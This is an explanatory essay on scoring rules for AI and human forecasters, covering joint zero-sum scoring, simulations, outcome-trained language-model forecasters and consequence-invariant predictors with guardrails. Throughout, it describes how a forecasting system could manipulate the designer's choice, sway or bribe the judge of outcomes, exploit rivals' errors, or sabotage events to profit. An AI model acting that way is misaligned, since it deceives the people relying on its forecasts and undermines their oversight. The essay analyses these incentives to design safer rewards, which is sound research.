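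A ranking of the outcomes is sometimes enough, as when an engineer can only make things worse. But people disagree about the ranking in an election, and a ranking doesn't help with a hidden defect unless it includes the defective launch as an outcome.

Oesterheld replied to Hudson that the designer doesn't have to write a utility function beforehand. She can wait for the result and then say how good it was. This works because an aligned payment depends only on the expected utility the forecaster predicted, which he can report directly, and the utility she obtained. If customers find a defect before payday, the manager can rate the launch lower even though nobody had listed that outcome.

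However, the engineer then gains by influencing her verdict. Suppose the curve is g(m) = 1 + m² and he has reported 0.8, so each unit of her utility is worth 1.6 to him. If the launch is a month late and he persuades her to call that 0.7 instead of 0.5, he earns an extra $3,200. Hudson notes that paying for realized utility can also fail when the outcome changes the designer's preferences or her ability to report them. He worries that a powerful AI system might use bribes or threats. Paying later allows more time for hidden defects to appear, but also for the forecaster to influence the judge.

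### Judging one result or a whole distribution

The rest of the exchange between Hudson and Oesterheld concerned which judgments people should have to make. In Hudson's scheme, the designer looks at a forecast for each option and picks the option she likes best, without ever having to put a number on what happened. Oesterheld asked whether this might be the harder task, since she has to compare whole probability distributions, which are "huge objects" in realistic settings. A launch described by 20 yes-or-no details has more than a million possible results, and the forecast for each option gives a probability for every one of them.

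Hudson answered that it is much safer for a person to choose after seeing what might happen than to have a system maximize a utility function she has stated. Maximizing a stated function pushes toward whatever the function leaves out, while comparing forecasts doesn't push in any particular direction. Hudson set aside the large problem of how to get a system to reveal what it knows when the observations it predicts are misleading. For example, a perfectly accurate forecast of next year's sales reports would look reassuring even if someone was going to falsify them.

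Oesterheld replied that the same safeguard is available under a decision scoring rule, which pays an adviser according to the designer's utility. The designer can ask a single forecaster for the full distribution under each option and choose for herself. She then computes the forecast's expected utility for the option she took and scores it against the utility she obtained. So having a person make the choice can't be a reason to prefer joint scoring.

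He also thought that asking people to judge distributions would invite more deception. Doing so rewards finding an option whose forecast looks good next to the others, and a clever system could exploit people's systematic mistakes about risk. He expected people to judge a single result much better.

Oesterheld is probably right about everyday results, since a manager can judge one finished launch more easily than a million possible ones. But his method works only if she is there afterwards and is able and willing to judge honestly. If an option has a 1 percent chance of a disaster she wouldn't survive, she can learn of the danger in time only from the forecast. His point about deception also depends on who gains from having an option chosen. Under Hudson's rule, forecasters don't gain from this as long as they agree, so the temptation to deceive falls mainly on whoever proposes the options.

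After a conversation with Johannes Treutlein, Hudson's coauthor on the early version, Oesterheld conceded that joint scoring has one clear advantage. It works for a designer with almost any preferences over distributions, whereas his own method assumes that she maximizes expected utility. He didn't think this mattered much, because he finds expected utility far more plausible than the alternatives.

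### Two forecasters in competition

Under a joint scoring rule for two forecasters, each receives his own proper score minus the other's, and only for the option that the designer takes:

S(r_1, i) − S(r_2, i).

The two payments always add up to zero. Neither forecaster controls the other's score, so for any given option, each forecaster still does best by reporting honestly. If both are honest, both get zero whichever option she takes, so neither gains by steering her toward the more predictable one.

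The designer also needs a rule for which forecast to act on when forecasters disagree. Hudson's rule is to use the more optimistic forecast for each option. The table shows this rule in the earlier case, where one option has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 25 percent. There, a single forecaster paid under the quadratic rule gained by claiming that the better option had only a 20 percent chance.

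| What the forecasters report | Option taken | First forecaster expects | Second forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Better | 0 | 0 |
| The first gives the better option 20% | Better | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both give the better option 20% | Worse | 0 | 0 |
| The first gives the worse option 60% | Worse | −0.12 | 0.12 |

The lie succeeds in the third row, but it isn't stable, because either forecaster could earn 0.09 by going back to 50 percent. The designer would then believe him and take the better option.

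Hudson proves that this holds in general when all the forecasters know the true probabilities for every option. In any equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no forecaster could gain by changing only their own, the designer takes the option she likes best and gets honest forecasts for it. Her preferences guide her choice but aren't part of the payment rule, which treats all outcomes alike. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can do this, so a designer is unlikely to get the same protection by accident.

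The optimistic rule may be hard to follow in practice. If one of two forecasters warns that an operation is deadly, a surgeon must be willing to ignore the warning. With two forecasters and a designer who maximizes expected utility, averaging the forecasts also works. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may not be able to move the average far enough to get the best option chosen.

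Hudson gives a medical example in which the difference could be fatal. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Under the quadratic rule, the best single forecast is exactly 70 percent, which has an expected penalty of 0.13 and leaves the patient without extra care. A forecast just above 70 percent would trigger the care, but its expected penalty would be 0.41.

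Asking for a forecast under each treatment doesn't solve this with one forecaster. He can falsely say that extra care would make death even more likely, so that the unit withholds it. His expected penalty is then 0.09, instead of 0.16 if he answers honestly. Two competing forecasters would have no reason to tell this lie, but neither would a single forecaster with a bonus of 1 for survival, who expects 1.64 if the patient gets the care and 1.01 otherwise. The bonus requires the hospital to state that it prefers its patients to live, which isn't a difficult value to specify.

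Joint scoring depends heavily on the forecasters sharing beliefs. Suppose two options have success chances of 60 and 50 percent, and the second forecaster wrongly gives the 50 percent option a chance of 10 percent. If the first forecaster is honest, the designer chooses the 60 percent option and he earns nothing. If he instead reports a 61 percent chance for the 50 percent option, the designer chooses that one, and he expects to earn 0.148 from the second forecaster's mistake. Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasters are copies of one model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

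Forecasters who profit from each other's errors also have a reason to cause them. Sempere and Lawsen observe that tournaments with relative scores discourage people from sharing what they know and can reward misleading others. In one case they recount, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a survey showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On PredictIt, a political prediction market, the price of a contract on her reelection fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that moving the market was a motive, though probably a secondary one.

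Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated designer with random preferences favored the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson trained the forecasting models on the logarithmic score and deliberately let the training account for how a forecast would change the designer's choice.

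A model trained alone became very accurate about the actions it steered the designer toward. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the designer's utility leveled off early. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the designer's utility was higher. In a second experiment, zero-sum training removed manipulation that a model had already learned. This worked fastest when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different random versions of the model, which is some evidence that small disagreements do no harm. But the simulation is far simpler than any real decision, and a real system might influence people in ways the simulation couldn't represent.

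None of this removes the incentive to act on the world directly. A joint score has the same form as a payment in a market, so an engineer can still profit by betting against his rival and sabotaging the launch. When the reader mentioned earlier raised this problem, Hudson replied that predictive models can by default only make predictions. That is a fair answer for a model that only returns a number, but developers increasingly give forecasting systems tools that let them do more than predict.

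### Language models trained on what happened

Developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding them with proper scoring rules once the outcome is known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model reads about a future event and gives a probability. Its reward is the quadratic rule minus a constant. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues used a similar method to improve a larger model's squared-error score by 27 percent. The trained model forecast better than a model seven times its size.

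The choice of curve matters when training models, as it does with people. Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper rules, keeping the model and questions fixed and changing only the reward. Training with the quadratic rule reduced the average squared error from 0.186 to 0.165, while a rule that bends mostly near a probability of one half reduced it only to 0.173. The logarithmic rule produced the best-calibrated forecasts, meaning that its probabilities most closely matched how often the events happened. The main comparison used a single training run for each rule, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

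Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list 18 ways of adapting models to forecasting, with rewards for accuracy, calibration, correct formatting and agreement with market prices. None of these rewards includes a preference about how events turn out. The same is true of the reward that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *AlphaBet* to train a model to search for news and update its forecasts as an event approached. It combined the quadratic score with a penalty for badly formatted answers. On one set of questions, the outcome the model rated most likely was correct 50.5 percent of the time, up from 41.6 percent.

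The omission is harmless for most of these systems. They train on past events, so they can't change the results, and every proper rule is aligned for a forecaster without influence. *FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to the problem because its agents forecast events that are still open and receive rewards as the outcomes become known. The agents can search for information, but their searches are unlikely to change an outcome such as an election result.

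In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 started with $200 and traded for 26 days on Kalshi, a US prediction exchange. The agent stood to gain or lose real money depending on events, so it had the same incentive for sabotage as any other trader. That incentive is small with $200, but the same design would work with a larger account and more powerful tools.

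Training on past events also doesn't determine what a model will do once its forecasts can affect the results. A model that has learned to seek high scores might keep seeking them after deployment, which Hudson lists among the ways manipulation could arise without anyone rewarding it. Competition between developers could have a similar effect by favoring systems whose forecasts happen to come true.

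### What an aligned reward would change

If a developer added an outcome bonus to such a system's reward, it would have no effect under the usual training method. For each question, the model writes several answers (eight in the experiments by Turtel and colleagues). The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes the above-average answers more likely. If the event happens, the quadratic rule gives 0.51 to an answer of 0.3 and 0.91 to an answer of 0.7. A bonus of 1 raises these to 1.51 and 1.91, but the gap is still 0.40. All eight answers are scored on the same outcome, so they get the same bonus and it cancels, as it does in a market.

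After the subtraction, each answer's training signal is 7/8 of the difference between its own score and the average score of the other seven. Apart from the factor of 7/8, this is Hudson's joint scoring rule for eight forecasters. An answer therefore gains nothing from a change that makes the event easier to predict for the whole group. But a model that could also act would still earn a high reward by giving an answer that differed from the others and then making it come true.

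Some versions of the method also divide by how much the rewards in the group vary, and Ye and colleagues show that this can distort the forecast. Suppose the evidence supports a 30 percent chance, but the scores vary twice as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. In a large group, training moves the model's forecast toward about 18 percent. A routine adjustment like this could therefore remove the guarantees of a correct payment rule.

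With three or more outcomes, a rule aligned against every shift would also remove a purely predictive system's incentive to learn how likely each outcome is. The system's developer would gain nothing from such a rule, because the system can't influence past events.

An aligned rule's bonus gives the system a stake in the result, which can matter if the system can act. Some researchers consider this a mistake in a system meant only to predict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of releasing a prediction never influence how the system learns. This excludes rewards for any effect, good or bad. It would also exclude a plain accuracy score for forecasts that can affect the events they describe, because a system that maximized its long-run accuracy might do so by making the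 world more predictable (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

Bengio and colleagues argue that causing serious harm through predictions alone would take many errors that fit together, such as underestimating the same danger across many questions. Very few possible predictors make errors in such a pattern, and training that ignores consequences creates no incentive to find them, whereas a reward for outcomes would, even if the designer meant well. They prove a bound on the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor, but it rests on assumptions about how training behaves. They also specify what data preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

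This proposal moves the designer's values to a separate guardrail, which blocks an action or an answer if the predictor assigns too high a probability to it causing harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that wants to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and another part of the system compares them with safety limits that people set in advance. Someone still has to decide which consequences count as harm and how much risk is acceptable.

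A gap in that list has different effects from a gap in a reward. If the manager's guardrail checked only for late launches, it would let through a plan to ship on time with a hidden defect, but the predictor wouldn't be paid $9,100 to find such a plan.
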